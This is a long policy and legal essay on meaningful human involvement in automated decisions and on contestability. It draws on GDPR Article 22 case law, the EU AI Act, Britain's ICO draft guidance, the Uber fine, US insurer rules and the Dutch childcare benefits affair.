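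Organisations can argue that Article 22 does not apply to them because a person takes the final step. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with one version of this argument in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked the agency to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision.

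The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise only the lender would owe the borrower an explanation, even though only the agency could give one. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

The judgment makes it harder for a lender to avoid Article 22 by having a bank clerk make the final decision after seeing the score. How much harder depends on what "draws strongly" means. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led to refusal almost every time. A lender that studies each file and usually agrees with the score would refuse such applicants about as often, so a court would have to find out how the lender reaches its decisions as well as how often they match the score.

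In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into that result. A complicated formula would not be enough, and neither would a description of every computational step, because she could not follow them. Telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to know.

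This helps someone refused because of a learned score, who may otherwise have no idea what counted against her. It helps less when the rule is simple. The grants agency could truthfully tell the funeral claimant that she would have qualified if her deposits had been R376 lower. She would know which figure had excluded her, but not why money for a burial should count.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

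In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposed wording of Article 22, under which an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Data protection authorities had read "necessary" more strictly, and did not let a company rely on it if there was an effective and less intrusive alternative. Under the proposal, an online lender with 50 applications a day would no longer have to show that no clerk could handle them, which it would find hard to do.

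The borrower would still have had the right to ask for a person afterwards, since the change replaced only the first two paragraphs of the article and that right is in the third. Because lenders, employers and platforms have contracts, the change would have affected them more than benefits agencies. Its main effect would have been that, in more cases, people had to request human involvement after they had already been refused.

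National governments resisted the proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of European digital rights groups, says the compromise text of February 2026 appears to have dropped them. A later EDRi article, *The Digital Omnibus*, says the proposal to weaken Article 22 is "no longer present".

The Council, which represents the governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes amendments on scientific research, breach notifications and sensitive data, among others, but mentions none to Article 22. This suggests that the governments still want to leave the article unchanged, although the summary may not cover every amendment. Negotiations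 will begin once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, so the Commission's version could still return. The existing wording remains in force in the meantime.

### In the loop or on the loop

Designers of automated systems distinguish between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. An official is in the loop if nothing happens to a claimant until she acts. She is on the loop if the system acts by itself while she watches and can intervene. If she is off sick, refusals wait for her return in the first case but still go out in the second.

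Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it. The article also says they should remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

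These requirements do not oblige an official to consider each case. An agency could assign one trained supervisor to a system that refuses thousands of people a day and plausibly argue that it had complied. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition cameras. At least two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police and border uses.

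The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to postpone them. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that national governments confirmed a deal on the amendments in May, and the Society for Computers & Law dates their adoption to 29 June. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

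A rule like the grant threshold may not come under Article 14. The Act lists AI systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, but its twelfth recital excludes from the definition of AI any system that only carries out rules defined by people. A program that adds up deposits and compares the total with R624 clearly fits that exclusion, as would the Robodebt calculation. Lawmakers had good reason to leave out ordinary arithmetic, because they were worried about systems whose behaviour is hard to predict, but predictability doesn't make a refusal any easier for a claimant to live with.

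### Britain's test for meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. British organisations may now make significant decisions by machine in many more circumstances, as long as they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information, and these may apply to decisions about disability benefits.

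The law's requirements depend on whether the decision was solely automated, which under Article 22A means that there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, interprets this phrase in draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* ("ADM" is automated decision-making). The guidance was still a draft in June 2026, and its details may change. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), which assesses the guidance's likely effects, says that a revised assessment will accompany the final version.

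The draft says that the person should review the decision while she can still affect it, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. She should have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks, and should consider the data and factors behind the decision. All of this should hold for every decision the organisation makes about someone.

Spot checks therefore fail the test. If an agency examines one in every hundred of 10,000 refusals, 9,900 claimants have had no person involved in their case. Articles 22A to 22D protect the individual, so even excellent checks do not provide human involvement in the cases nobody examined.

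Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement either. The regulator reasons that designers finish their work long before any decision about a particular person, so they cannot change its outcome. Nor does it count if an official only types in the data, because the system then decides without her. A reviewer who does look at the case must do so before the organisation applies the decision to the person. A review after a complaint may be one of the safeguards, but it cannot turn an automated refusal into a human one.

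In the draft's example of involvement that does count, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and a manager in the personnel department reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The example does not mention whether the manager asked why the employee was late. The regulator's last criterion concerns the factors on which the decision "was based", and the decision in the funeral case was based on the bank total. An official could therefore understand the software, have full authority to overrule it, check the total carefully and approve the refusal without learning about the burial. The draft describes its criteria as non-exhaustive, so the final version could add that a reviewer should be able to seek relevant facts the system does not hold.

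Ministers can also change the test. Section 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which covers the police and other law enforcement bodies, lets the Secretary of State decide, through regulations that Parliament must approve, whether human involvement counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case. Article 22D contains the same power for everyone else. A minister could use it to rule that a two-second review is not meaningful, or that a signature is enough.

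Under the police provisions, an investigating body may withhold the ordinary safeguards for reasons such as protecting an inquiry or national security, but it must then reconsider the automated decision as soon as practicable, with meaningful human involvement. An official has to do this without being asked because a suspect who does not know about the decision cannot object to it.

### When applying a rule is not a decision

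The safeguards apply only if the system has made a "decision". According to the ICO's draft, a system makes a decision only when it assesses someone's data in some way, and "applying a rule that a human has already set" is not enough. Its example is a business that chooses which payment cards to accept. The software that rejects a card is only carrying out the business's choice.

Suppose a British agency ran the South African grant rule. Officials chose the threshold, and software adds up each claimant's deposits and refuses anyone whose total is above it. The agency could argue that its officials made the decision when they wrote the rule, and that the software made no decision about the funeral claimant. If that argument succeeded, she would have no right under Article 22C to tell anyone about the burial. She would still have her general data protection rights, but the right to have inaccurate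 data corrected, for instance, wouldn't help her because her data is accurate.

The draft gives good reasons to reject this reading. In another of its examples, a social security system "automatically evaluates" whether someone is entitled to a benefit, and how much, on the basis of profiling. The regulator treats this as a solely automated decision with legal effects. Data protection law defines profiling to include automated processing that evaluates a person's economic situation, and adding up a woman's deposits to find out whether she can support herself seems to fit that definition. The total matters to the agency only because of what it is supposed to show about her means, which counts against any reply that the program only adds and evaluates nothing.

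The draft's list of legal effects supports the same conclusion. It includes calculating how much tax someone owes and issuing a fine, which usually consist of applying fixed rules to recorded facts. If applying a fixed rule were never a decision, much of that list would be pointless.

The view that a rule's author decides every case under it is also in tension with what the draft says about designers. The regulator refuses to count designers' work as human involvement because they never consider the individual case. If the rule's author decides every case, an agency still benefits from that work, because it can say that the software made no decision for anyone to be involved in.

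The grant rule would therefore probably come within the safeguards, but a cruder rule might not. Suppose the agency refuses everyone who applies more than 30 days after losing a job. The software compares two dates, which is difficult to call an evaluation of anybody's circumstances. A man who spent those 30 days in hospital needs the money as much as anyone, and no official has considered what should happen to people like him. Yet under the draft's reasoning, a human has already made the decision. If the agency replaced the date limit with a score based on 200 variables, it would clearly owe him the safeguards, so he would be better protected against the more complex system.

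The regulator could cut the passage from its draft without much loss, because the requirement of a significant effect already keeps trivial automation out of the rules. A shop that rejects a type of payment card rarely affects anyone's life significantly, so the safeguards would rarely apply even if the rejection counted as a decision. The draft also states only the regulator's view, and a court could read "decision" more broadly, as *SCHUFA* does. British courts may take account of that judgment, although it does not bind them.

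### Uber's deactivated drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022, the largest penalty so far for breaking Article 22. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system automatically suspended a driver's account when it flagged the driver for suspected fraud or when the driver's customer ratings were too low. It closed the accounts of drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while they were locked out. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

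The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator, CNIL, through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says that these were automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". Given that finding, the Dutch authority did not need to decide how much thought a reviewer must give to a case.

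Uber disputes the decision. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports that a spokesperson told Reuters the fine was disproportionate and that the company's policies include human reviews. If those reviews took place only after a driver had complained, the original deactivation was still automatic, and Uber would have to show that one of the exceptions in Article 22 allowed it. The European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and that no court has yet given a final judgment.

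In an earlier Dutch case, several drivers sued Uber after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the appeal, notes that nobody from the company had spoken to them or heard their side. Uber said that employees in its risk team had examined the cases. A district court accepted this in 2021, so the drivers had no claim to the information that people are owed about automated decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding in 2023. Uber had not shown what its staff were qualified to do or what they had done, and the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic.

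The drivers needed two rounds of litigation to establish that. A newer EU law, the Platform Work Directive of 2024, should spare others some of the trouble. It requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, so the worker doesn't have to prove first that the company used only software. Platforms must also protect the staff who oversee their systems from dismissal or discipline for overriding them, which addresses one reason reviewers let bad decisions stand. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

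### Dismissals and medical denials in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22, but some states have rules for particular decisions. Several of these cover health insurers' refusals to pay for treatment. In California, since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny or delay care as medically unnecessary. Insurers may use AI in the process, but the software must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups. Since September 2025, Texas has barred companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part.

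Requiring a doctor is a weak protection if the doctor only has to sign. Qualified doctors at Cigna refused claims in an average of 1.2 seconds each. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 goes further by requiring a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. An insurer could still break this law without being caught, because independence is hard to observe from outside. But its records of how long each review took could become evidence of a violation, which they would not be if the law required only a doctor's signature.

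Efforts to protect employees have had more mixed results. In 2025 California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, partly because he thought its restrictions were too broad.

California's privacy regulator had meanwhile finished its own rules, which businesses must follow from January 2027 when they use automated technology for significant decisions, including dismissals. The rules apply when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid them, an employer needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The requirement to consider other relevant information goes further than the British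 draft, because the reviewer has to look beyond what the system used. The rules also differ from the draft on simple tools, exempting calculators and spreadsheets only if they do not replace human decision-making. An employer that automatically dismissed everyone whose spreadsheet row showed five late arrivals would still be covered, even if a manager had chosen the number five. The rules cover only businesses, so they would not apply to a state benefits office.

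### How a reviewer can remove a right

Under Article 22 and its British replacement, an organisation owes people special safeguards when no human was meaningfully involved in a decision, so adding a human can remove those safeguards. Suppose a British agency issues 10,000 refusals a month and a tenth of the claimants would object if they could. The agency could organise the work in several ways.

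| Arrangement | Staff time per month | Refusals a person considers | Safeguards under Article 22C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses, and an official spends ten minutes on each objection | 167 hours | 1,000 | Yes |
| An official spends five seconds approving each refusal | 14 hours | None | Yes in law, but the agency may deny it |
| An official spends ten minutes on each refusal before it goes out | 1,667 hours | 10,000 | No |

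An agency that wants to save money has an incentive to adopt the arrangement in the second row. Its officials spend 14 hours clicking, and it can then describe its software as a tool that supports them and stop inviting objections. This is unlawful by the regulator's criteria, because the officials' involvement is not meaningful and the claimants therefore keep their rights. But the agency initially classifies its own system, and a claimant whose letter carries an official's name has no reason to suspect that the official spent five seconds on her case.

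It is hard to tell how common this is. The ICO's assessment reports that in 2024 only 1 per cent of British businesses that handle digital personal data said they used automated decision-making. It also reports that many organisations prefer labels such as "decision support". The regulator infers that many systems retain some human involvement. That may be right, but organisations whose staff approve everything would use the same label. In a survey that relied on self-reporting by organisations that use AI, 84 per cent said they checked its output, 67 per cent said they checked it significantly, and only 2 per cent reported no oversight.

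The regulator tells organisations to record how a human was involved. A record that shows who reviewed a case, how long she spent, what she could see and what she asked will help to expose a nominal review, which a box marked "reviewed by a human" will conceal. Because the claimant has no access to the evidence, courts can also require the organisation to prove its reviewers' role, as the court in Amsterdam did.

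Even in an honest agency in the third row, human involvement can cost a claimant the right to explain. The official spends ten minutes on the funeral claimant's file and has the authority to pay her, but the bank statement does not mention a burial and the official does not think to ask. This counts as meaningful human involvement under the British criteria, so the claimant loses the right she would have had under Article 22C, if software alone had refused her, to make representations and contest the refusal. She can appeal only if the benefits legislation allows it.

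Lawmakers could avoid this by making the safeguards depend on the effect of the decision instead of the absence of a human. Article 86 of the AI Act partly does this. It entitles people to an explanation when someone makes a significant decision about them based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person made the final choice. But it does not entitle them to a hearing, and it does not help anyone whose application was refused by a program too simple to count as AI.

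## How affected people and the public can reopen a rule

An explanation is of little use to a refused claimant unless it helps her get the decision changed. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. Scholars disagree about how much it should cover.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability narrowly, as giving someone information she can use to demand that a decision about her be revoked. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, not prove a mistake. They treat whether the system should be used at all as a separate question of justification, on which the developers and the agency carry the burden of proof.

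They contrast this with a broader definition from Kars Alfrink and colleagues' *Contestable AI by Design* (2023), which treats contestability as a procedural relationship between the people a system affects and the people who control it. The relationship lasts as long as the system is in use, and those affected can call for human intervention against unjust or illegitimate decisions as well as mistaken ones.

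Under the narrow definition, the grants agency could send the funeral claimant her bank total, the threshold and a list of deposits. That would be all she needed if the bank had counted the R1,000 twice, but the total is right. Her case depends on the burial, which she already knows about, and which gives her grounds for a review only if the agency's rules treat the purpose of a deposit as relevant. Under the broad definition, she could also argue, alone or with other bereaved families, that burial money should not count towards the threshold, and somebody with power over the rule would have to respond.

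Huang and Grote have a good reason for keeping the two apart, since claimants rarely need the validation studies that would justify a system used on millions of people, and few could assess them. With an explicit rule, though, a single refusal may be the first evidence that the rule is badly drawn. If the official who hears the claimant can consider only her file, and only experts can question the threshold, the experts may never hear about burials.

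### Wrong facts, wrong reading, wrong rule

A claimant can argue that the agency got the facts wrong, that it misapplied the rule, or that the rule should not apply to her case. Each argument needs different information and a reviewer with different powers.

| Challenge | What the funeral claimant might say | What she needs to know | What the reviewer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts were wrong | The bank counted one deposit twice | The data behind the total | Correct the data and repeat the calculation |
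| The rule was misapplied | A gift for a burial is not "income" under the regulations | The legal text and the software's version of it | Reject the agency's interpretation |
| The rule should not govern this case | Even if it is income, I can't live on money I gave to an undertaker | What the threshold is for | Make an exception, or get the rule changed |

An online appeal form with a box marked "bank information incorrect" only lets a claimant dispute the facts. A free-text box would allow all three kinds of argument, but it doesn't help the claimant if the reviewer is only allowed to check the sum.

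The usual explanation for an automated refusal is a counterfactual, such as "you would have been accepted if your income had been R500 lower". Such statements are easy to produce and understand, and a company can generate them without revealing how its model works. They can expose a factual error. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. If the bank tells her that she would have qualified with a debt-to-income ratio below a certain figure, and she knows that hers is already below it, she has found the mistake. But the bank could equally tell her that a bigger deposit would have been enough, which would reveal nothing about the error. Huang and Grote recommend showing people their data and asking them to check it.

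Counterfactuals are much worse at exposing a misapplied rule, because they vary the applicant's data but not the program. Telling the funeral claimant that she needed lower deposits assumes that deposits are income. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) makes a similar complaint that advice on how to get a better result next time (called "recourse" in the technical literature) usually begins only after somebody has set the target. Ji is writing about larger choices, such as a career, but the complaint applies well to the grant.

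Counterfactuals are most useful to a challenger when a system relies on something it is not allowed to use. "You would have been offered an interview if you were white" is strong grounds for a complaint. But the employer has little reason to volunteer that statement and can instead offer a harmless one that is also true, such as "you would have been offered an interview if you had a PhD". Checking every possibility is also laborious, because characteristics may matter only in combination. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if she were a white woman or a black man, but accept her if she were a white man. With three suspect characteristics there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

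Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people ask the system a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a caseworker who knows the law and the model. The number is limited because someone with unlimited questions could reconstruct the model or work out private information about other people. The proposal is untested. The funeral claimant could ask what would have happened if the R1,000 had been wages, and she would get the same refusal. That would prove that the program treats wages and burial money the same, which the agency would probably admit anyway.

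Her argument most resembles another of their examples, in which a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets often lack iron, but this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron, so the usual pattern does not hold for him. The claimant can similarly say that her deposits do not indicate her means, even though deposits usually do. The hospital has good reason to listen to the patient because it wants a correct prediction. The agency, however, can reply that the threshold applies whether or not it predicts her means correctly, and an explanation of the software will not help her rebut that.

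Members of the public seem to want more than an explanation. For *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Some participants called an explanation the foundation of an appeal. One preferred the most accurate system even without explanations, as long as she could appeal and discuss the result with someone. People also wanted "negotiability", the researchers' term for the ability to go beyond the formal criteria. The scenarios were hypothetical, so the study is evidence of what people expect but cannot show whether negotiation would have led to better decisions.

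### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents spent eight years arguing in court that the tax office had misread a benefits law and was ruining families over small shortfalls. Since 2005, working parents had received an allowance in advance for most of their childcare costs and had to pay the rest themselves. The tax office checked afterwards, and if a parent could not prove that she had paid the whole bill, it cancelled her allowance for the entire year and demanded all of it back.

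A decree in the Staatscourant (2019), the Dutch official gazette, illustrates the scale of the problem. A nursery charges €10,000 for the year. The parent receives €9,000 and should add €1,000, but she pays the nursery only €9,500. Under the "all or nothing" approach, she would have owed the tax office the full €9,000 because she was €500 short.

The law did not clearly require this. Under Article 26 of the act on income-related benefits, a parent whose allowance the tax office revised downwards owed "the entire amount of the recovery", but the article did not set that amount, which depended on the revision. The highest court for such disputes, a division of the Council of State (Raad van State), later acknowledged in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), a review of its own conduct, that the childcare legislation did not specify what should happen to parents who could account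 for only part of the money.

The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, reports that in 2009 the State's own lawyer suggested that the tax office give a lower allowance to parents who had not paid their contribution, and then assess each case individually. The tax office chose the strict reading instead.

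The first cases to reach the judges, in 2011 and 2012, were those in which this reading was easiest to defend, because the parents could prove almost no payments or none at all. One family could account for €1,600 out of €60,000. The court approved full repayment, and from late 2012 it did the same for parents who had paid most of their bills. Its review lists the reasons: a uniform reading treated everyone alike, parliament had deliberately left out a general hardship clause, and politicians were demanding tougher action against fraud.

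Judges at the Rotterdam district court saw the problem early. They reduced repayments in proportion to the shortfall and wrote to the higher court about the issue. Judges from both courts discussed the letter in February 2014, but the higher court kept overturning rulings that departed from its case law. In July 2018, it rejected a mother's argument that the recovery violated her right to family life (annotated in Barkhuysen and Van Emmerik, 2019).

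Parents also struggled to find out what they had to answer. They could complain only through a call centre, and the Venice Commission reports that staff had apparently been instructed since 2013 not to help them. The tax office also seems to have kept its general instructions out of the files it gave the courts. Members of the Tweede Kamer (2019), the lower house of parliament, asked why one parent had to fight the State's lawyer up to the highest court before winning in April 2019. They said the tax office had promised at the hearing to look again at her bank statements, but had still refused her entire 2013 allowance over a relatively small difference.

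The court changed its position on 23 October 2019, although Parliament had not amended the provision. According to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, one of its two rulings that day recognised that the existing law left room to calculate the allowance differently when a parent had paid part of the cost. In the other, which Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) annotated, the court required the tax office to weigh the interests at stake before demanding money back. At the same rate of 90 per cent, the parent in the gazette's example would now receive €8,550 for the €9,500 she had paid, so she would repay €450 instead of €9,000.

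The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the legislature, the administration and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. It promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. That November, the court apologised and admitted that it could and should have changed its approach earlier. Three years later, a government commission still found the rule of law in a "state of neglect", according to Dutch News' *Too many people are not being protected by the law, report says* (2024).

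Software contributed to the affair, but a law requiring a human to make every decision would have changed very little. From 2011 the tax office used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check, and the model used citizenship as one sign of possible fraud. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and unlawful. But officials decided that a family should lose its whole allowance over a small shortfall, and judges agreed with them. A separate anti-fraud team assumed that 80 per cent of the recipients it was investigating were "bad".

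The judges kept deliberating, and wrote in their review that they had wrestled with the childcare benefits cases and taken half-measures. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration quoted in Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), argued that the law did not oblige the tax office to demand such disproportionate sums, so the courts did not have to approve them.

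### Records that a claimant can use

The affair is a hard test for proposals to make automated decisions easier to challenge. The best known is in *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the American law professor Danielle Keats Citron. Due process is the US Constitution's guarantee of fair procedure, which normally includes notice of a decision and a chance to respond.

Citron wants agencies to build software that records the facts and rules behind each decision, so that the letter to the claimant can include them. Hearing officers should know about automation bias and explain in detail any reliance on the computer's output. Agencies should publish their code, test it against cases with known answers, and avoid automating decisions that call for discretion. One of her examples is Colorado, where programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

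The agency pays for all this, but the claimant still has to bring the challenge. Citron argues that courts should consider how many other people benefit when one hearing exposes a fault in the code. Frank Pasquale, in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), gives the example of a Michigan system that accused more than 40,000 people of benefit fraud. Reviewers later found that 93 per cent of the charges were wrong.

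American courts have applied only parts of Citron's programme. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that Idaho had violated disabled people's right to due process by setting their care budgets with an unreliable formula. Pasquale warns that agencies could avoid such duties by paying people to give up their protections. He imagines a state that offers disabled people an extra $20 a month if they agree to let a machine end their benefits without appeal, and he thinks courts should refuse to enforce that agreement.

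Better records would have helped many Dutch parents. Between 2012 and 2019 the tax office labelled roughly 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent. The label was unjustified in 94 per cent of cases, sometimes because nobody had properly recorded a reason for it. But a perfect record of the parent's €9,000 debt would have shown that the tax office applied the all-or-nothing approach as it intended, and she could still have lost in court with that record in 2015.

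### Room for hardship

A hardship clause lets an official depart from a rule when applying it would be unreasonably harsh. The claimant usually asks for the exception and describes her circumstances, and the official grants it or explains the refusal. This process addresses the objection that the rule should not govern the case, which better records cannot resolve.

The Dutch considered a general clause before they passed the benefits act. The Council of State's advisory division told the government that a scheme of this size needed one. The body that represents the courts warned that a general clause would cause disputes and frequent appeals. Parliament voted down broad versions and adopted a narrow one that covered only the test of a family's assets. It extended the clause in 2020, after the harm had occurred.

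The absence of a clause also limited what judges could do. Dutch courts do not normally weigh proportionality where an act of parliament leaves no room for it. In 2019 the court changed course and found room in one part of the childcare legislation, but Drahmann and Jongkind (2021) point out that it still would not test another mandatory rule in that legislation for proportionality without an explicit provision. Parents affected by that rule still needed parliament to act.

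A clause does little for people who have never heard of it, yet most of the burden of invoking it falls on them. An agency could take on some of that burden by looking for harsh results itself. The parent in the gazette's example faced a demand 18 times her shortfall, and a program could easily send every demand of more than, say, twice the shortfall to an official before the letter goes out. This kind of comparison would not identify cases like the funeral claimant's.

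### Public approval before use

In the first stage of Green's proposal, an agency must publicly justify using an algorithm before the system launches. It must show that no ban covers this use, that the decision does not depend heavily on individual discretion, and that the algorithm has passed rigorous tests for accuracy and fairness. If officials will oversee the system, the agency must also test whether they can, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who will do the job. It must keep monitoring the staff after the launch.

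In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification and can reject it. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology, after a public report and an open meeting. For state and federal agencies he suggests notice and comment, the American procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final version responds to them. Courts can enforce this procedure. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Arkansas upheld an order that stopped the state from using a new formula to allocate home care, because the state had probably not given the public proper notice.

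Green found no existing policy that required agencies to test human oversight before deployment, so there is no record yet of how well his full scheme works. The Dutch case shows that the second stage could fail. Elected politicians chose to leave out a general hardship clause. When a few members of parliament later asked for the repayment rules to be investigated for harshness and relaxed somewhat, the majority voted against it. Many voters at the time associated benefit claimants with fraud, and participants in a public hearing might well have endorsed the strict approach.

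The first stage might have done more good. If the tax office had needed to publish what its approach would cost a parent who was €500 short, politicians would at least have known what they were approving. The Venice Commission recommends writing a review date into new legislation, so that officials have to look for such effects once the law is in use. This also seems necessary, because hardly anyone can foresee every burial or missing receipt when approving a rule.

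### Learning from appeals

Agencies could also treat successful appeals as evidence about the rule. Reviewers would record whether each reversal concerned the facts, the application of the rule or the rule itself. Once enough reversals shared a cause, the agency would have to change the rule or publicly defend it. It would also have to reopen similar cases itself, so that only the first few claimants would need to appeal.

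The American Social Security Administration has done part of this. In *A Government Success Story* (2015), Gerald Ray and Jeffrey Lubbers describe how the agency's Appeals Council recorded its reasons for sending disability cases back to judges, found the most frequent errors, and used them to improve training and guidance. Ray helped run the programme, so this is an insider's account. The council looked mainly for departures from existing policy, so its data would not reveal a bad rule that every judge had applied correctly.

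The reasons for reversals can be as informative as how many there are. When British tribunals began recording their reasons in 2012, the most common reason for overturning a decision on disability benefits was convincing evidence that the claimant gave in person. The original decision-makers had mostly failed to find out what claimants could have told them, so a department that looks for the fault in its software will miss the cause.

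Appeals did eventually inform the Dutch court, which explained in 2019 that the large number of cases had shown how serious the financial consequences were. By the end of 2020 it had received 1,875 appeals about childcare allowance and ruled on 1,591, of which about 1,000 concerned allowances cut to zero. But these appeals were easy to overlook because they made up little more than 1 per cent of its caseload. Counting reversals would not have helped either, because the court was overturning the decisions that favoured the parents. A warning system therefore also needs to count dissenting rulings from lower courts, complaints to the ombudsman and objections from the agency's own staff, all of which existed in the Netherlands years before 2019.

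### Who appeals, and what exceptions cost

Any scheme that relies on appeals must account for how few people bring them. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that people with insurance from the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1 per cent of refused claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. Appeals were more common in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public insurance for older Americans. According to KFF, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the 3.2 million refusals to approve treatment in advance that year, and 81.7 per cent of these appeals succeeded at least in part. British tribunals have recently changed about two-thirds of the decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, that reached a hearing.

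High success rates on appeal suggest that many good claims are never reviewed. They don't mean that most refusals are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Medicare Advantage appeals reversed about 306,000 refusals, but 2.8 million more were never reviewed. If even a fifth of those would have been reversed, another 565,000 patients would have won their appeals.

The people who appeal may also be those with the most help. Hazel Genn and Yvette Genn estimated in *The Effectiveness of Representation at Tribunals* (1989) that a skilled representative raised a claimant's chance of success in British social security appeals from 30 to 48 per cent, but their comparison was not randomised. In a later randomised trial, James Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak offered law students' help to some Americans with appeals about unemployment benefit (*Randomized Evidence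 in Legal Assistance*, 2012). The offer had no detectable effect on who won and delayed the outcome. However, some people without the offer found representation elsewhere, and the judges were used to questioning claimants who had none.

Together, the two studies suggest that an agency can reduce the advantage of having a representative by simplifying hearings and having the judge look for the relevant facts. The Dutch court reached a similar conclusion about its own work, and now says judges should actively investigate when a citizen faces a much stronger opponent. Reopening similar cases automatically would help even more, because it would also benefit people who never appealed.

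Defenders of strict rules also object that exceptions bring back unequal treatment. Two officials applying the same hardship clause may treat the same burial differently, and the Dutch judges cited equality as a reason for their uniform approach. Yet that approach treated a family that could account for €1,600 out of €60,000 the same as a parent who had paid €9,500 out of €10,000. The proportional calculation is also a fixed rule that anyone can apply, and it distinguishes the two cases without relying on an official's sympathy.

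The tax office had a better argument about incentives. Suppose the parent in the gazette's example passes on her €9,000 allowance but never pays her own €1,000, and the nursery does not pursue her for it. Under the proportional rule, her allowance falls to 90 per cent of €9,000, or €8,100, so she repays €900. Even after being caught, she is €100 better off than if she had paid. A government that adopts the proportional rule therefore probably needs a separate penalty for deliberate non-payment. To apply it, officials would have to establish whether a parent was cheating or had simply lost a receipt, which they did not have to do under the all-or-nothing approach.
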